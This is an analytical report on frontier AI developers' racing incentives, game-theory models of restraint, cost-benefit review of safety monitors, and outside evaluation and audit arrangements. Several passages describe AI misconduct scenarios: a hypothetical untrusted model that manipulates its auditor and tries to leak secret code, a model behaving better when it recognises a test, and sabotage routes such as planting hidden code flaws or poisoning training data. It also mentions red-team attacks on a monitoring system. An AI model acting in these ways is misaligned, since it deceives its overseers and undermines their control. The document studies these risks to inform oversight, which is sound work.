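Besides this analysis and the approval by its board and Trust described earlier, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. These requirements are useful, but they don't include an estimate of how competitors would respond if Anthropic slowed down, so the company could complete the analysis without testing the argument's weakest premise.

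The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
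| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said in November that it had met. The first two commitments may therefore matter soon. Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic cited when it changed the policy. In the example with five developers, Anthropic would have to match the other four if they all had good safeguards, but that commitment would not apply if even one lacked them. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

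Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may adjust safeguards it already requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It promises to share information that supports this last claim.

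These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly relaxing its rules because of a rumour about a rival. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a low standard if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still meet it. The condition that overall risk not meaningfully increase would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

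### What models of the race show

Researchers have used game theory to work out when developers would sacrifice safety to get ahead. The models show which facts the marginal-risk argument depends on, but they can't predict how real companies will behave.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams that each choose, once and for all, how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

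safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1, which means no risk. A lead of 1 is the advantage a team would gain by giving up all its safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80%. A close race is therefore dangerous, especially when each team thinks the other's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

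The price of compute can also affect how much safety racing developers choose. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) studies developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Cheaper compute lets them buy more of both, but overall safety still falls if the extra safety spending doesn't make up for how much harder the more capable systems are to make safe. If the safety tax is small, developers keep safety high even when their capabilities are similar. Cheaper safeguards, such as Anthropic's newer classifiers, could therefore also reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

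Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that developers must divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more developers in the race, the industry shifts resources towards speed, which makes the race faster and more dangerous. Above a certain number of developers, they keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off.

A hypothetical example shows why a company would join a race even if it would prefer that nobody raced. Suppose four companies are already racing, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would cost a fifth company $100 billion whether or not it took part. If the fifth company stays out, its expected loss is $40 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, but it also has a one-in-five chance of winning $100 billion if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to $34 billion, so it joins.

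This result could explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it and ask for regulation. In UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may support common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The effect of government resource limits on risk depends on the number of companies. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. This raises the risk when there are many companies, but can lower it when there are few, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

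Gan calculates how large a reduction in danger would persuade a racing lab to accept a month's delay. His measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The lab accepts the delay if

fall in cumulative hazard ≥ (number of labs × monthly discount rate) + reward for getting ahead

With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the first part of the required reduction is 0.75%. The reward for getting ahead adds 7.5%, which brings the total to about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because no lab loses its position and the labs count the danger to all of them instead of each counting only a third.

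| Rule for three labs | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free racing, 5% of compute for safety | 50% | 75% |
| Free racing, 25% of compute for safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common speed, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common speed, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In the second row, labs undo part of the benefit of extra safety work by racing faster. The same could happen under rules that regulate safety spending but not speed. The percentages are illustrative. Gan reused the 75% from an example in his single-developer model, and he set the strength of competition so that racing labs would use half of their compute for capability research. The model therefore can't show how strong competition between real labs is.

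The most direct test of whether companies can restrain themselves is by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a danger that could end their profits permanently. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which broadly means waiting for safety to catch up. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

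lower cutoff = (1 – g) × (α – β)

upper cutoff = (1 – g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's capability. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs for the danger level are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is stable but lasting restraint isn't. Above 1, pacing is stable but all-out racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, either can last.

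The middle range matters most for the marginal-risk argument, because there the premise that restraint won't slow rivals can be self-fulfilling. Both firms race if each expects the other to, but if they expect each other to pace, both can do so and be better off. A firm that slows down alone against a determined racer does end up worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that does this gets 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

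Secrecy makes it harder because, if rivals can see only released models, a firm can speed up privately and build a lead before anyone responds. If rivals respond six months late and g is 0.5, that lead would be worth three months of full-speed work. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

Armstrong and his co-authors found the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so each has a reason not to provoke the other. Real developers can adjust their speed repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more relevant to them, though a developer close to a decisive lead might treat its next choice as the last one that matters.

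The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models stopping as permanent and finds that each firm would like to stop second, even with good monitoring. RAND's model of competition between countries is also pessimistic, suggesting that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

### Did restraint spread in September 2026?

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

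That pledge is the clearest sign that one developer's restraint can influence another. But a developer gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and admitting them doesn't let a rival take the lead. Anthropic was more cautious with investors about slowing down, and thezvi interprets its prospectus to mean that it won't slow down alone.

Both companies also continued to release models in the same period.

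| Company | What it held back | What it released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, paused in September; later, the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Astra, starting shortly before the September pause |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of a new model, postponed from November to January | Claude Opus 5.5 and other products, in the autumn before its share sale |

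A company can slow its next model while selling the one it has finished, so these releases don't prove that the promises were insincere. But the pauses don't show that one developer's restraint led another to slow down. OpenAI's summer pauses came before Amodei's essay, and Amodei attributed Anthropic's later delay to the company's own safety standards, not to anything OpenAI had done. Better evidence would be a developer that slowed down because a rival had, and said it would speed up again if the rival did.

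On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed their main joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits might still make each AI system safer, but in his model they wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

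## Making the reviews reliable

A developer that reviews its own safety measures can get the numbers wrong by accident or skew them towards the answer it wants. Nobody appears to have compared many AI developers' forecasts with what happened. Economists have done this for government regulations and large public projects, and found errors in opposite directions.

### How past forecasts went wrong

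In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted costs of 28 regulations, mostly American, with later estimates of their actual costs. They called a forecast accurate if it was within about 25%. The predicted total was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3.

This doesn't mean the rules achieved more for their cost than predicted. Regulators often misjudged the baseline or expected more companies to comply than did, so the rules both cost less and achieved less than forecast. The predicted cost of each unit of pollution removed was too low about as often as it was too high, except under rules that used economic incentives, where companies found cheaper methods than expected. In a 2006 follow-up on 61 rules, Harrington found that 16 forecasts of the benefit-cost ratio were accurate and that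 the rest were split fairly evenly between too high and too low.

Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester studied 2,062 public investment projects in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) and found that planners underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. On average, rail projects cost about 40% more than planned and delivered about 34% less benefit. At those averages, a railway expected to return $2 for every $1 spent would return 94 cents. Dams cost almost twice as much as planned. Roads cost about 24% more than planned, but their benefits were close to the forecast.

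Incentives probably explain part of the difference. People who want to build a railway gain from a low estimate, while regulators get much of their cost information from companies that don't want the rule. Estimates for a safety measure could be wrong in either direction. The team that wants to build a monitor has a reason to estimate low, like the railway's promoters, and the product team that would lose chips to it has a reason to estimate high, like the regulated companies. The compute needed to run Anthropic's classifiers has fallen, which resembles the cases in which regulated companies found cheaper methods.

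Compliance with safety measures can be incomplete in AI too. Anthropic did not have its biological weapons filters on for 133 million exchanges with contractors, so a review that assumed the filters were always on would have overstated both their cost and their effect.

The rail percentages don't apply directly to an AI monitor, but they could replace the invented correction for optimism used earlier. With costs 40% higher and benefits 34% lower, the full monitor's net benefit would fall from $60 million to $10 million a year. The more serious difference is that a monitor's benefits are disasters that didn't happen, which a developer can't count the way a railway counts passengers. The developer can learn from experience how far off its cost estimates were, but it will struggle to do the same for the benefits.

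### Testing the monitor's numbers

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. Each row in this table changes one input to the full monitor's calculation and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Range tried | Net benefit per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $30 million to $60 million | $70 million to $40 million |
| Fall in the yearly chance of harm | 0.3 to 1.5 points | –$10 million to $110 million |
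| Size of the harm | $2 billion to $50 billion | –$20 million to $460 million |

The monitor passes across the whole price range, so the developer could stop arguing about the price and spend its time on the other two rows. But changing one input at a time can miss a bad combination. The monitor still passes if it lowers the chance by only 0.6 points or if the harm is only $6 billion, but if both are true, it loses $4 million a year.

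Break-even analysis gives the switching values described earlier. The full monitor pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the $10 billion harm by 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the original 2%. For a $40 billion harm, 0.1 points would be enough. Upgrading from the small monitor would have to cut the chance of the $10 billion harm by another 0.3 points to break even, but the estimated cut is only 0.2.

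A reviewer who can't assign any probabilities to the possibilities can instead use the minimax regret rule. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The reviewer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets below come from the net benefits calculated earlier for three sizes of harm.

| Option | Harm is $1 billion | Harm is $10 billion | Harm is $1 trillion | Largest regret |
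| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | $0 | $70 million | $9.96 billion | $9.96 billion |
| Checks only the riskiest requests | $2 million | $0 | $1.97 billion | $1.97 billion |
| Checks all requests | $30 million | $10 million | $0 | $30 million |

The rule selects the full monitor, although the small one is better at the central estimate. If the reviewer drops the $1 trillion column, the rule selects the small monitor, whose largest regret is then $2 million. So the answer can depend on which cases the reviewer lists, and someone who wants a particular answer could add or remove a column.

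Gan applied minimax regret to a regulator that must set the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety before it knows how well safety research works. In his model, committing early to a constant share does only slightly worse than knowing the facts first. This doesn't hold when safety research also makes models more capable, because the regulator then doesn't know how much will be lost under its rule.

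A total also doesn't show who bears the costs. The next table uses the assumptions from earlier examples that the developer bears 20% of any harm and that the two monitors cost users $10 million and $50 million a year in blocked or delayed work.

| Group | Checks only the riskiest requests | Checks all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | $6 million | –$20 million |
| Users | –$10 million | –$50 million |
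| People who would bear the rest of the harm | $64 million | $80 million |
| Total | $60 million | $10 million |

Both totals are positive, but upgrading to the full monitor costs users $40 million and gives outsiders another $16 million of protection. A reviewer who saw only the totals would know that the small monitor was better, but not that the main reason was the loss to users.

Past spending should have its own place in the review, where everyone can see that it has no effect on the total. Suppose the full monitor's $40 million is made up like this:

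| Item | Amount | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype built last year | $25 million | Listed but excluded |
| Rent owed on chips whatever happens | $12 million | Listed but excluded |
| Profit lost by taking those chips from customers | $15 million | Counted |
| New staff and equipment | $25 million | Counted |

Listing the excluded rows lets an auditor challenge their exclusion. For example, if the developer could sell the prototype's hardware for $5 million, that $5 million isn't a sunk cost, and the cost of going ahead rises to $45 million.

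### Better estimates of risk

These tests show which numbers matter, but a reviewer still needs a source for them. In quantitative risk modeling, analysts break the path to a harm into steps and ask experts for a range at each step. A computer then combines thousands of random draws from those ranges.

The research group SaferAI did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The researchers estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. For these estimates, the researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. They also used language models as simulated experts. The human experts and the language models both had to judge what a given score on a hacking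 test would mean for real attacks.

That judgement is the weak point, because the test problems a model solves may only loosely resemble real attacks, and simulated experts may repeat errors in the text they were trained on. The random draws reflect the experts' stated uncertainty but don't measure their actual error.

A developer can still learn from the experts' disagreement. Suppose five experts say the full monitor would cut the yearly chance of harm by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 points. The average is 0.8, twice the break-even of 0.4, but two of the five estimates are below break-even. Before averaging, the developer should find out whether those two experts know a way to evade the monitor.

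Experts can estimate only the dangers they have thought of, and structured hazard analysis can help find more. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tested one method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then maps everything that controls part of the system, including people, software and AI models. For each instruction that passes between them, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the instruction never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out why each of those failures might happen.

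Mylius applied this to an imagined AI company that uses an untrusted model for research and wants to stop it from leaking secret code. In one scenario, the model slowly persuaded the human auditor to approve its work. In another, staff detected an attempted leak but were slow to shut the model down because they were under pressure to finish a project. The causes he listed for that delay included a cost-benefit mistake, in which managers underestimated how much damage a leak would do compared with interrupting research.

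Mylius argues that the method doesn't deserve its reputation for being expensive. He cites a Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. According to Google, fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time means half-time and an engineer costs $1 million a year, the pilot cost about $400,000. In the running example, an analysis at that price would pay for itself if it led to changes that cut the yearly chance of harm by 0.004 percentage points.

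Google's claim relies on hindsight, however, and a service failure is easier to trace than scheming by a model. Mylius studied only one of 18 hazards in detail and had no inside information from a real AI company. He recommends that developers run their own pilots and record the time spent, so that they can do a cost-benefit assessment of the method itself. The analysis also produces no probabilities. The developer could use it to discover that staff might ignore the monitor's warnings, but someone would still have to estimate how often.

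A developer can bring the evidence together in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind's framework calls for. Anthropic (2025) published something close to one in its pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer or a government. Anthropic argued mainly that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. It then checked these claims against nine specific ways the model could lead to disaster, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning a later model's training data.

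Laying the argument out like this shows which claims support the conclusion, so readers can tell when the argument no longer holds. Anthropic expected that models might soon be able to subvert many of the tests it had used. It also said its staff didn't understand the routes well enough to agree on a probability, so even a careful safety case may not provide the number the basic rule requires.

A safety case can also become a formality. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good safety case used to prove that its writers understood the system, but that this can no longer be assumed when staff work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent argument for them. They propose that whoever makes the decision should also write a statement of what they do and don't understand, and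 be ready to explain, predict and answer challenges.

They tried this on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and on a published argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. Working through the examples led them to change both the imagined system and the argument for it. They wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone.

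### Fixing the rules before the results

Even good estimates won't help if a developer decides what counts as a pass after seeing them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found some evidence of this problem in large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure. After researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, but choosing the measure after seeing the results had probably made many treatments look better than they were.

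The developer could set its criterion before testing the full monitor. The small monitor leaves a 1.2% chance of harm, and the upgrade has to remove another 0.3 percentage points, a quarter of that. The developer could therefore plant some dangerous requests and commit to buying the upgrade only if it stops at least a quarter of those that get past the small monitor. The less the planted requests resemble real ones, the less reliable this test is. A company can also change its criteria, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, but a public record of changes at least lets outsiders see when they happened.

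The person who applies the criterion shouldn't lose money or status for saying no. In Mylius's scenario of the late shutdown, security staff lacked the authority to overrule research managers. A developer could give a veto to a safety officer whose pay doesn't depend on revenue, or to directors who own no shares. They might block too much, because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine. They should therefore have to explain the benefits lost as well as the harm avoided.

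Afterwards, someone should compare the forecast with what happened. Anthropic requires each risk report to cover changes in its safeguards since the last report, missed goals, and certain decisions to use models internally between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable. This is a good start, but it falls short of scoring the company's estimates against actual outcomes.

Disasters are too rare for a developer to check its forecasts of them against outcomes. If a monitor cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one rises only from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the monitor worked. The developer should also forecast things that happen often, such as false alarms, running costs and the share of planted attacks that get through. If those forecasts are regularly wrong,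 its estimate of the chance of a disaster deserves less trust.

### What outside reviewers have done

METR has publicly reviewed more of Anthropic's risk arguments than any other outside group. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the conclusion, but thought several supporting claims were weak. One worry was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

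A release decision can't use evidence that exists only after release. The weeks without a known incident were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because incidents can go undetected. Anthropic hadn't yet found the January test incident involving an early version of the same model.

In May, METR said Anthropic's evidence about automated research was inadequate, though it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. The review was already out of date by then, because it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report two to three months later, on 20 October and 5 November.

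METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions while criticising the arguments for them. The risks may really have been low and the reports badly argued, or a reviewer may find it easier to criticise a method than to contradict the company that gave it access. The next few years should help show which explanation is right, if a report with a doubtful conclusion comes up for review.

Outsiders have been most clearly useful when they tested something themselves. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Developers should use tests like this to estimate how much their monitors reduce harm. If outside testers showed that the full monitor lowered the chance of harm by 0.7 points instead of 1, it would still pass the basic rule when compared with having no monitor,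 but it would fail if the reduction were only 0.3 points.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. A company could pass this second check and still have made a bad decision, because the check covers only procedure.

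### Embedded evaluators and audits

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch a model being developed instead of testing the finished product. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised to match the commitment. The two companies then had to settle what the evaluators could see and publish, and the terms have varied a lot.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | Main limit |
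| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Yes | Narrow investigations only |
| METR at Anthropic, October | No, but it can require narrow redactions | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | It can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |

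METR (2026) disclosed the June condition at the top of its post. By October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the final terms were probably better than the companies' opening position.

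OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Among other things, the team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried to subvert it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of groups but says they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

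Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

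An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the actual pollution was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

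A similar fund could pay AI evaluators, with a regulator assigning them. This independence would remove a reason to lie, but it wouldn't make a poor test accurate. Rechecking the results would also be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, because two honest evaluators can disagree about the same model. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results get less reliable as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing several that work together.

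Most of this work remains voluntary, including the outside audits that six companies promised in the White House accord. Illinois has a law that gives outside audits a legal basis. How much an audit adds to a cost-benefit review depends on whether the auditor may question the company's judgement or only confirm that it kept the right records.

A review of one company also can't show how it differs from other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. Repeating the study regularly would let readers check whether different developers mean the same thing by "low" risk.

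### What government practice offers

For decades, US agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, requires them to recognise that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify, and to issue a rule only if they reasonably determine that the benefits justify the costs. A separate White House office reviews the analysis before the rule can be issued, so the agency that wants it isn't the only one checking the analysis.

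The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised them in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. Agencies must separate effects they can price from effects they can only count, and describe the rest in words. For effects they cannot price, the circular recommends break-even analysis. For rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, agencies should formally analyze the probabilities.

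A developer could fill in the same form for the full monitor.

| Kind of effect | Benefits | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priced | $100 million of harm avoided | $40 million for the developer, $50 million for users |
| Counted but not priced | Number of banned accounts | Number of people whose conversations the company stores |
| Described only | Lessons that other developers can use | Loss of privacy, discouragement of legitimate research |

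The priced effects leave a net benefit of $10 million a year. The developer's leaders would then have to decide whether the unpriced costs exceed the unpriced benefits by more than that. This is the right question, though they might disagree about the answer. If the form left out the bottom two rows, the monitor would seem to pass without anyone having to make a judgement.

Government practice has its own failures. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded in 2008 that economic analysis had had little effect on American regulatory decisions. Agencies sometimes write the analysis after they have chosen the rule, and they rarely go back to check it, which is one reason Harrington and his co-authors had only 28 rules to study. A developer that copied the government's process without the outside reviewer could easily have the same problems.

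### False precision and delay

Critics of formal analysis say it makes guesses look like measurements. The monitor's net benefit of $60 million comes from multiplying an invented probability by an invented harm, and a real review could look just as precise with evidence not much better. An executive who wants to release a model can cite such a figure, while staff with a vague but well-founded worry have no figure to cite in response.

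A decision made without numbers still relies on guesses about probability and harm, but nobody can check them because they aren't written down. It is better to avoid false precision by giving rougher estimates than by leaving them out. Reviewers could write that the monitor passes if it removes at least a fifth of the risk, that three out of five experts think it does, and that the other two know of a way around it. Where experts can't defend even a range, as with Anthropic's report on Opus 4, reviewers should say so and not invent one. Mylius similarly argues for qualitative analysis of events that have never happened.

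Formal analysis can also delay a measure that people need now, and opponents can prolong the delay by repeatedly asking for another study. If the review of the full monitor took three months and the developer waited for it, society would lose an average of $15 million in net benefits. The developer can avoid most of this loss by running the monitor during the review and dropping it if the review goes badly. But a public release of a model's weights can't be undone, so the review should come first.
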